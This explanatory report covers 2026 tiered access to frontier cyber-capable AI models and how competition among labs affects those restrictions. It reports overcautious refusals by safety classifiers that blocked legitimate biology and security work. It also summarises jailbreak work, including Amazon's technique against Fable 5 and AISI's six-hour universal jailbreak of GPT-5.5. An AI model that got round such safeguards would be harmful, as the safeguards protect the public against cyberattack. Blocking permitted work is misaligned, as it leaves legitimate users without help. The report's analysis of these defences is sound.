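# Can restricted access to frontier AI models survive competition among labs?

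## How do AI labs restrict access to their most capable models?

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train some of the most capable AI models. Since the spring of 2026, both have offered their newest models in tiers. The public tier is open to any customer and has safeguards against misuse. The restricted tier has fewer safeguards and is open only to users who pass a check of their identity, employer and purpose. Most of these users work in computer security or biology. Restricting access can lose a lab business, because customers it turns away can try another lab, and a competitor could hope to attract them by letting everyone in. How well the tiers survive that competition depends partly on how the labs have designed them.

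Labs restrict access to their most capable models because the skills used to find software flaws and fix them can also be used to find flaws and attack them. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability, and code that takes advantage of it an exploit. Defenders write exploits too, to test whether a flaw is dangerous and whether a patch has fixed it. Anthropic gives the example of scanning code for vulnerabilities, which a company might do to protect its own software but which could also be the first step of a cyberattack. Such skills are called dual-use, and the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, asks for the same things as a criminal hacker, so the difference is who is asking and whether the company has given permission.

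Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against.

### Withholding a model, or only some of its functions

A lab can withhold an entire model from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the group at about 40 organisations. An expansion in June brought it to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company held the model back because, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse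 of the model's hacking skills. This method is crude because it also denies the model to people who would never write an exploit, such as an accountant who wants it for ordinary work.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic switched to selling the model to the public with some of its functions withheld. It released the same underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5, for vetted Glasswing members, had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic charged the same price for both.

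Much of the work of separating the two falls to safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or answers and block them. Suppose a Fable 5 user asks for an exploit for a known flaw. The cybersecurity classifier sorts requests into four categories, which Anthropic has published:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, including exploit development, and also the search for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find.
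- Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems that are already publicly accessible.
- Benign use includes debugging, patching and reading logs.

A request for an exploit counts as high-risk dual use, so the classifier stops Fable 5 from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic considers this fallback a far better experience than an outright refusal. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed practically as well as Mythos 5.

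The classifiers also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. It says it aims to make them so slow and costly to find that it can catch an attacker before the damage spreads.

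### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic sets its classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as those that are clearly harmful, and calls this extra band the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for it. A wide margin lowers the chance that the classifier misses a harmful request. It also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were never very dangerous. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

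In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

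Access restrictions also hinder legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so someone asking for help with a lab result could get the weaker model. The figure of under 5% of sessions averages over all users and surely understates the burden on security teams and biologists, whose normal work lies inside the blocked areas. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher's commentary, described the filters as quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating, but granted that Anthropic was consistent in using them.

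Anthropic drew harsher criticism for separate safeguards, initially invisible to users, on requests for help developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after the backlash, made the safeguards visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Vetting

Labs check who the user is because a classifier cannot distinguish a penetration tester from an attacker. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI offered in May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, which blocked fewer security requests. A smaller group, at first defenders of critical infrastructure, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive of the three.

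OpenAI asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner to check for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the target, which was a test service, and read back its system information. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, so the access levels differed mainly in what users could get the model to do.

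OpenAI reorganised the programme in August, under the name Daybreak. As OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains, Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained both to refuse less and to do better at certain specialised tasks. The company measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits together. The public version completed 1.5% of them, Blue 2.0% and Red 95.0%. Blue barely differs from the public version here because GPT-5.6 Sol has also learned in training to refuse such requests, and removing an outside filter does not undo that. (The test says little about the everyday defensive work for which OpenAI recommends Blue.)

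Giving the wrong person access has become more dangerous since then. In September, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber capability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools, the model can find unknown vulnerabilities in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

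Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three levels in October 2026. The table sets them beside OpenAI's two.

| Level | Who may apply | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
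| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding vulnerabilities, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, security testing |

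Anthropic requires more checks for greater access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An independent researcher applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID, describe the work, and possibly take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a company's own red team, which imitates attackers to test the company's defences, must prove that the company runs a security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that is at least a year old. The team must also name its leader, give evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

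Anthropic can reject even an honest applicant because it considers the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Much of the vetting relies on what applicants say about themselves. Organisations attest to their own security controls, and Anthropic does not observe clients authorising penetration tests. The labs therefore continue monitoring after they grant access. Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It is also developing a version that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. OpenAI requires hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts, which is sensible because anyone who took over a vetted account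 would gain its access. Anthropic prohibits some acts at every level of its programme, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Passing one check does not lift the other safeguards, so the blocks on biology still apply to an approved security team. Anthropic kept the same design in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), with Fable available to everyone and Mythos by application.

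### Why the lab has to host the model

All of these controls depend on the model running on computers that the lab or its cloud partners operate. Anyone who had the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, could run it without the classifier and retrain it to stop refusing, and the lab would have no record of it. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its parameters are available to download. A lab that hosts its model can replace a classifier, cut off one customer or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did for nearly three weeks in June after a US government order.

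Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated warnings by default. Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, does not yet support this review, and for now only customers with a data-retention exemption can use the programme there.

Developers can still copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The copy need not have any safeguards. When a request looks like distillation, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model. Anthropic estimates that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

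Hosting also makes the limits easy to remove. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Anthropic could give everyone Mythos without training anything new. OpenAI would only have to offer its existing cyber models to all its customers. Either company could restrict access again later, but users would keep whatever vulnerabilities and exploits they had found in the meantime.

### Opening, loosening and unravelling

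Opening a capability means making it available to the public after it had been limited to a restricted tier. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it opened Mythos-level coding and office work but kept the hacking skills restricted.

Loosening access, by easing vetting, admitting more users or blocking fewer requests, is a partial step in that direction. The number of blocked requests can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because a lab has decided to permit more. In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%, largely through better accuracy. The cut was mostly in everyday health and educational questions, while professional research in fields such as virology stayed blocked. The next month's release, described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, brought about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, partly because Anthropic had begun to let the public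 use Fable to discover vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

Labs can also loosen restrictions by offering a restricted model through a product. Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security, even if they have never joined the verification programme. Competitors can also loosen a lab's restrictions unintentionally. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 was to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, so the rule covers less each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

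Unravelling happens when one lab opens access to a restricted capability and the others follow. How easily it could start depends on whether labs restrict access independently or under a shared rule or agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI currently practise parallel restriction: they restrict similar capabilities, each largely by its own decision, and either could stop without breaking a promise to the other. Coordinated restriction would bind several labs to a shared rule or agreement. Anthropic has taken a step towards it by drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would let companies and governments agree on how bad a breach is, but it would not oblige any lab to keep a capability in a restricted tier.

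## What have rivals done when a lab held a model back?

AI labs had held models back before 2026. In three well-known cases, the model or something close to it reached the public within nine months, and rivals played a different role in each.

### GPT-2, DALL-E 2 and LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fluently, on 14 February 2019. It released only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a bigger version in May and a third on 20 August. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own copy of the largest version. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

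OpenAI released the largest version on 5 November. It said it had kept to its original schedule, even though others had published larger models since August, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The copy made the restriction largely pointless for its last eleven weeks, but probably did not end it sooner.

OpenAI had commercial rivals for DALL-E 2, an image generator it presented on 6 April 2022. It admitted people from a waitlist, partly because it worried about faked pictures of real people. In July it began inviting a million people from the list. On 22 August the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and whose content filter users could switch off. OpenAI dropped its waitlist 37 days later, on 28 September.

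OpenAI may have let everyone in because it was reacting to its rival, because it had improved its safeguards, or because it had planned to all along. The dates fit all three explanations, and the same three come up throughout 2026. OpenAI credited stronger filters and what it had learned from early users. The July invitations also show that it was widening access before Stable Diffusion came out. But a waitlist protected very little once anyone could download an alternative, and it gave impatient customers a reason to do so.

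Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and gave the model's parameters only to researchers it approved case by case. By 3 March someone had posted a link to the parameters on the forum 4chan. On 18 July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. The leak can't have been the only reason for the wider release, because Meta had long published its AI research and wanted outside developers to build on its models while OpenAI and Google sold access to theirs.

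DALL-E 2 is the closest of the three precedents to today's restricted models because OpenAI ran it on its own computers, as labs do now, whereas OpenAI and Meta gave out GPT-2 and LLaMA as files. OpenAI opened access to DALL-E 2 within weeks of a rival's release.

### April and May 2026: OpenAI answers Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI models. Some of Anthropic's competitors could therefore use the restricted model from the first day.

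OpenAI appeared to respond on 14 April with *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI at first offered it only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. At the same time, it expanded its vetting programme to include thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, when Glasswing had about 50 organisations. OpenAI objected in principle to hand-picking users because it did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit people by objective criteria such as identity checks, automated as far as possible.

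Constellation Research (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*, considered whether the release was merely "Anthropic envy" but thought that a more secure way of releasing dangerous models was emerging. The dates partly support that view. OpenAI had started the vetting programme in February, two months before Mythos Preview, and was already working with a few organisations on more permissive models. But OpenAI had more than a week to prepare a response to Mythos, because a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Most likely, OpenAI had its own plan for a restricted tier, and Mythos influenced when it announced the expansion and perhaps how large the expansion was.

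About nine days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* called it the company's answer to Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested whether it was as good at hacking as Mythos. One test was a set of separate expert-level exercises, such as writing exploits for memory flaws and taking apart disguised malware. Another was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from finding a way in to reaching a protected database. AISI thought the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second simulation involved an industrial control system.

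The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the first results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| AISI test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level exercises, first comparison | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Company network, first comparison | 2 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
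| Company network, later results | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial control system, later results | Not solved | 3 of 10 attempts |

In the first comparison, the gap between the two models on the exercises was within the margin of error. The newer Mythos did better and was the first model to complete the industrial simulation. But each model had only ten attempts, so luck could easily explain a score of six to three. Neither simulation had active defenders, so the results apply best to small, poorly protected networks.

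Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were close in skill, but OpenAI had put its model on general sale, as Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic's extra caution may therefore have been unnecessary. It also mentioned a theory that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the whole public anyway.

AISI measured what the models were able to do, but the public got GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so the comparison weakens Anthropic's case less than it appears to. In the React example, the standard version declined to write a working exploit. An unvetted customer could not get exploits from either company just by asking.

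However, AISI also tested those safeguards, and its researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step attacks. OpenAI updated its defences several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. For a time, at least, a skilled attacker could probably have used the public GPT-5.5 to get much of the capability that Anthropic was restricting to its partners.

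Better safeguards are therefore a weak explanation for GPT-5.5's general release, and OpenAI's existing policy is a stronger one. On 14 April, OpenAI had written that its safeguards were good enough for the broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful models coming soon. It planned to restrict only models that it had deliberately made more permissive. GPT-5.5's release followed that policy, which rivalry with Mythos would also have made convenient.

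OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic on the podcast *Core Memory* of using fear to promote Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. On 7 May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber and restricted it to defenders of critical infrastructure. It had restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in the same way in April, so this was not a reversal. The two companies disagreed about how much to hold back. Anthropic withheld the entire model, while OpenAI withheld only a permissive version of a model it sold to everyone. OpenAI said it expected access to broaden as identity checks and misuse monitoring improved, so any later widening of the programme would be consistent with its stated plan.

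### June: Anthropic widens Glasswing, then releases Fable 5

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted after GPT-5.5 came out. On 2 June it expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new partners were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

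Anthropic said in the same announcement that it still lacked the safeguards that general release would require, so improved safeguards cannot explain this expansion. The expansion could have been planned, since the company had spent several weeks consulting its partners, the security industry and the US government, and believed that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. Competitors also mattered, though Anthropic presented them as a security concern rather than as rivals for customers. It expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and it wanted defenders to fix their software first.

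A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is unlikely to have built and tested the missing safeguards in that time. The release is easier to reconcile with the earlier announcement given that Anthropic had asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong, by the company's account, but far from precise, as biologists soon noticed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quoted Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, saying the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

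Penn told Fortune that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its guardrails, and that it had wanted to make the model generally available, safely, "as soon as we could". So Anthropic accepted a lot of needless blocking in order to release the model earlier. It had said since April that wider access depended on safeguards. That plan and the safeguards explain why Anthropic could release Fable 5, but not why it was in a hurry.

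Competition may have influenced the launch date. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale for nearly seven weeks. Nolan noted that Anthropic had also confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch, and a company about to court investors would like to have its best product on the market. No public document shows that either fact affected the date. The price, twice that of Opus 4.8, slightly supports the theory about computing power. A high price reduces demand for something scarce, but companies also charge more for something better.

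Anthropic released Mythos 5 to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and did not put the hacking functions on general sale. When it began to restore service after the government-ordered suspension later that month, selected US organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5, according to *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access* (Edwards, 2026).

### Google builds a restricted tier of its own

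Google chose to restrict access to its cybersecurity model, as Anthropic and OpenAI had with theirs, rather than compete by selling it openly. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), published on 21 July, describes a small, cheap model that Google tuned to find and patch vulnerabilities. Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, through a code-security agent called CodeMender, citing the model's dual-use nature.

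Google had reason to be cautious, because during internal work the model had written a fully reliable exploit that got past two standard defences against such attacks. Quartz (2026) relayed CNBC's view that the release put Google in a position to narrow Anthropic's lead. Caution and commercial competition are compatible explanations, since Google entered the market by opening another restricted tier.

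The restrictions also hindered a competitor in Popa and Flynn's tests. When Google compared models on flaws in its Chrome browser, the newest rival model it could include was Claude Opus 4.6, because more recent competing models refused the task.

Google named its tier the Fairwind Program on 2 September. By then it had more than 650 partners, according to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms so that they could strengthen their systems before attackers got similar tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms. Google runs background checks on applicants, and partners must track which employees use the model. Partners may analyse malware, or simulate attacks with the target's permission, for defence or academic research, but may not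 share or resell their access. Other Google Cloud customers can also use CodeMender, with Google's publicly available models.

### September: OpenAI staggers the release of Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after slowing the launch for extra safety work. Organisations in its Daybreak programme received the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the staged release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos and reported that the early access was meant to give businesses time to deal with vulnerabilities.

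A head start of a few days isn't much time for that. Anthropic had said in June that the slow part of security work was now checking, reporting and patching the flaws that models find. OpenAI kept the more important limit. It reserved Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, and admitted that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt work that had nothing to do with security.

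OpenAI clearly planned to widen access in this case, because it announced the restricted and general releases together. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models that same week, so OpenAI was willing to annoy some of its customers with false alarms even when they had plenty of alternatives.

### Did Google have a safety reason for holding back Gemini 4 Carbon?

In the autumn Google began releasing its main models in stages too. It announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September and opened it to developers on 13 October, according to Diario TI's *Google presenta Gemini 4 Carbon y lo reserva primero a defensores*. On 28 October it announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected cyber defenders. It made Carbon widely available on 10 November, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

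Google said it would gather feedback and refine the safeguards before releasing Carbon more widely, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). The model's abilities make this safety reason believable. With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, a test of turning vulnerabilities into working exploits. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Google also put Carbon through voluntary testing with the US government before release. After the general release, it kept a special version for security work inside Fairwind, according to India TV News' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers*. Google would have had little reason to keep that version restricted if it had wanted only publicity or time to add computers.

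Outsiders cannot see what changed between the two dates, or how much the delay improved safety, because Google published no separate safety report for Carbon. At the general release, Google said its protections block 99% of offensive uses, according to Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon disponibile per tutti*. Attackers can try repeatedly, though. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Google may notice and cut off such a person first, so monitoring matters as much as the blocking rate.

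Google also limits Carbon in the Gemini app to subscribers who pay $100 a month. This probably has nothing to do with safety and looks like ordinary rationing of an expensive product. A lab can have both commercial and protective reasons for limiting the same model.

Google seems to have been following a routine when it made Carbon generally available, rather than replying to Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 one day earlier. It opened Carbon 13 days after announcing it, the same interval as for Argon, which it had released earlier. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model* also quotes a post from the day of the announcement in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised that Carbon would become widely available "soon".

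The position of Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much less clear. Neither is known for a vetting programme on the scale of the other three, but their models may still refuse what the others block. They may also have had less to restrict. On a general index of AI ability in late October, Carbon scored 59, while Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 50 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 34, according to Hindustan Times. The index is only a rough guide to hacking skill, since Carbon was just two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on it but the gap on ExploitGym was much larger.

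### November: fewer blocks on Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

Fable 5.1 had already cut cyber interventions by about 60%. If the two figures measure the same thing, users met roughly a sixth as many cyber blocks in November as they had five months earlier, in the summer (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, nearly all the blocks it removed had been stopping harmless requests, and the classifier became more accurate. This is plausible because the safety margin was so wide at the start, and Penn had said in June that Anthropic expected needless fallbacks to decline. But the claim of equal robustness comes from Anthropic itself, and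 the percentage of blocks removed doesn't show how many were removed because the classifier improved and how many because Anthropic decided to permit more.

Anthropic was under clear commercial pressure. Carbon had taken first place on the general index twelve days earlier, at an introductory price of $2 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text by which labs charge). Fable 5.1 cost $10. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, so it cut both the price and the number of blocks on the same day.

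Still, Carbon probably did not cause the looser cyber blocking. The AI newsletter thezvi pointed out that Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards resemble those of Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was already on the market when Google announced Carbon, so Anthropic seems to have applied to Fable a standard it was using elsewhere. Rivals may have influenced that earlier standard.

The change to Claude Security is harder to attribute to a better classifier. When Anthropic described this code-scanning product in June, it ran on public models such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic then decided to let more customers benefit from its restricted model by giving Enterprise customers Mythos 5.2 through the product, even without vetting. The step fits Anthropic's plan, since the company had long said that far more defenders would need such tools. It also gives Anthropic an attractive product to sell to companies that would otherwise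 have to wait for vetting, and Google was already selling code scanning to all its cloud customers. But Anthropic went further than Google, which kept its special cyber model for vetted partners.

The product's design provides part of the protection. Claude Security scans code, watches for new flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them, which is much narrower than letting someone ask Mythos for anything. But a list of unpatched flaws would still be valuable to an attacker.

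### What the dates can show

The timing of the announcements is weak evidence that each lab was answering the one before, because there were so many announcements. In the 70 days from 2 September to 10 November, about five days in six fell within two weeks after one of the Google or OpenAI announcements described above. If Anthropic had picked the date of its November release at random, it would still very likely have seemed to be responding to a rival.

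Dates are more useful for ruling out causes than for establishing them. OpenAI's vetting programme started two months before Mythos Preview was announced, so it cannot have been a reaction to the announcement. A repeated interval is also informative, as with Argon and Carbon. But dates can't show whether a lab brought forward something it would have done anyway. That would take internal evidence, such as a launch plan with its original date or the test results the company had when it decided.

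The time between a restricted release and a public one did get shorter over the year:

| Restricted release | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Fable 5, 9 June | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Promised "in the coming days" | Days |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | 13 October | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 28 October | 10 November | 13 days |

Either growing competition or better preparation would produce this pattern. In April Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted for such a model, while Google built Carbon's safeguards on those it had just developed for Argon. Google DeepMind describes its work on Argon as strengthening safeguards before broad availability, which implies that it planned a broad release from the outset. The rows also come from three companies with different policies, and the only company that appears twice took the same time both times.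 In each case the lab kept withholding some hacking functions or a more permissive version after the public release, so the shrinking gap applies only to the rest of the model.

### Has any lab opened what its rivals restrict?

The release of GPT-5.5 is the closest case to a rival undercutting another lab's restriction. OpenAI gave the public a model about as skilled as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was limiting to roughly 50 organisations, and GPT-5.5's safeguards failed a six-hour test. In late April, Anthropic therefore had an excuse to lift its own restriction, but it kept Mythos Preview restricted for more than another month. When it did release a public model of that class, it blocked more than it thought strictly necessary.

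However, this was a fairly mild test of Anthropic's resolve, because the customers most affected by the restriction could not switch to a frontier lab without one. OpenAI did not advertise exploit-writing to the public, so penetration testers tired of Anthropic's refusals would have met similar ones at OpenAI unless they passed its checks.

Anthropic's decision in September to let the public look for vulnerabilities with Fable may be another case of a lab offering publicly what a rival restricts. OpenAI lists the same kind of work among the uses of Daybreak Blue, which requires verification, but its public models may allow it too. They help with a good deal of security work, and Blue is for the cases where their safeguards get in the way. Nobody can say which company's public models are more permissive without a test that gives both the same requests.

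None of the releases in this sequence offered the general public the advanced exploit development that the labs reserve for vetted users. Competition is easier to see in how many people each lab vets and admits. OpenAI announced places for thousands of individuals when Anthropic had about 50 partners. Anthropic then quadrupled Glasswing, Google entered with more than 650 partners, and in October Anthropic let individuals apply for the lowest level of its reorganised programme. These numbers are not directly comparable, since an organisation may have one user or hundreds, but all three labs have been admitting more people.

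Meanwhile, models on general sale have also become good at finding vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1, a recent restricted model, found 78.3% of them. Opus 5.5, which is on general sale and which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic relies on those safeguards to keep the public from using all of that skill.

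## What does a lab gain by opening a restricted tier, and what by keeping it closed?

Whether Anthropic would profit from selling the withheld exploit-writing skill to everyone depends mostly on how much the company is holding back. A lab that withholds an entire model loses the sales of its best product, but if it withholds only exploit-writing, it loses just what penetration testers and a few other specialists would have spent.

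### Sales and customers

AI models earn most of their money while they are new. When Anthropic published its prospectus for investors in October 2026, models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for 63 days, about a third of those six months, so withholding a whole model is expensive.

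Anthropic also has large financial commitments that it must meet regardless of sales. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put them at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than the payments due. The company could cover those payments with its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, but its plans depend on sales continuing to grow.

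Losing a customer early can cost a lab much more than that customer's first bill. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) explained that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending about $900. If a security team picks a competitor because Fable blocks its work, Anthropic could lose that growth in spending, including on coding and office work that the safeguards don't affect.

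Lost business might also come back, because many developers evidently switch models easily. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open-weight models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. But Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the spending there, Yeni Şafak also reported. Developers seem to have moved their cheap, routine work to open-weight models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest.

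Opening the hacking functions would do little for a lab's place in the general rankings. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by four points with its safeguards and its fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. Labs can also advertise the scores of models that few people can use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic's leading score on a test of scientific work in November came from Mythos 5.2. But independent rankers need access to a model, so a lab that withholds one completely must rely mainly on its own figures.

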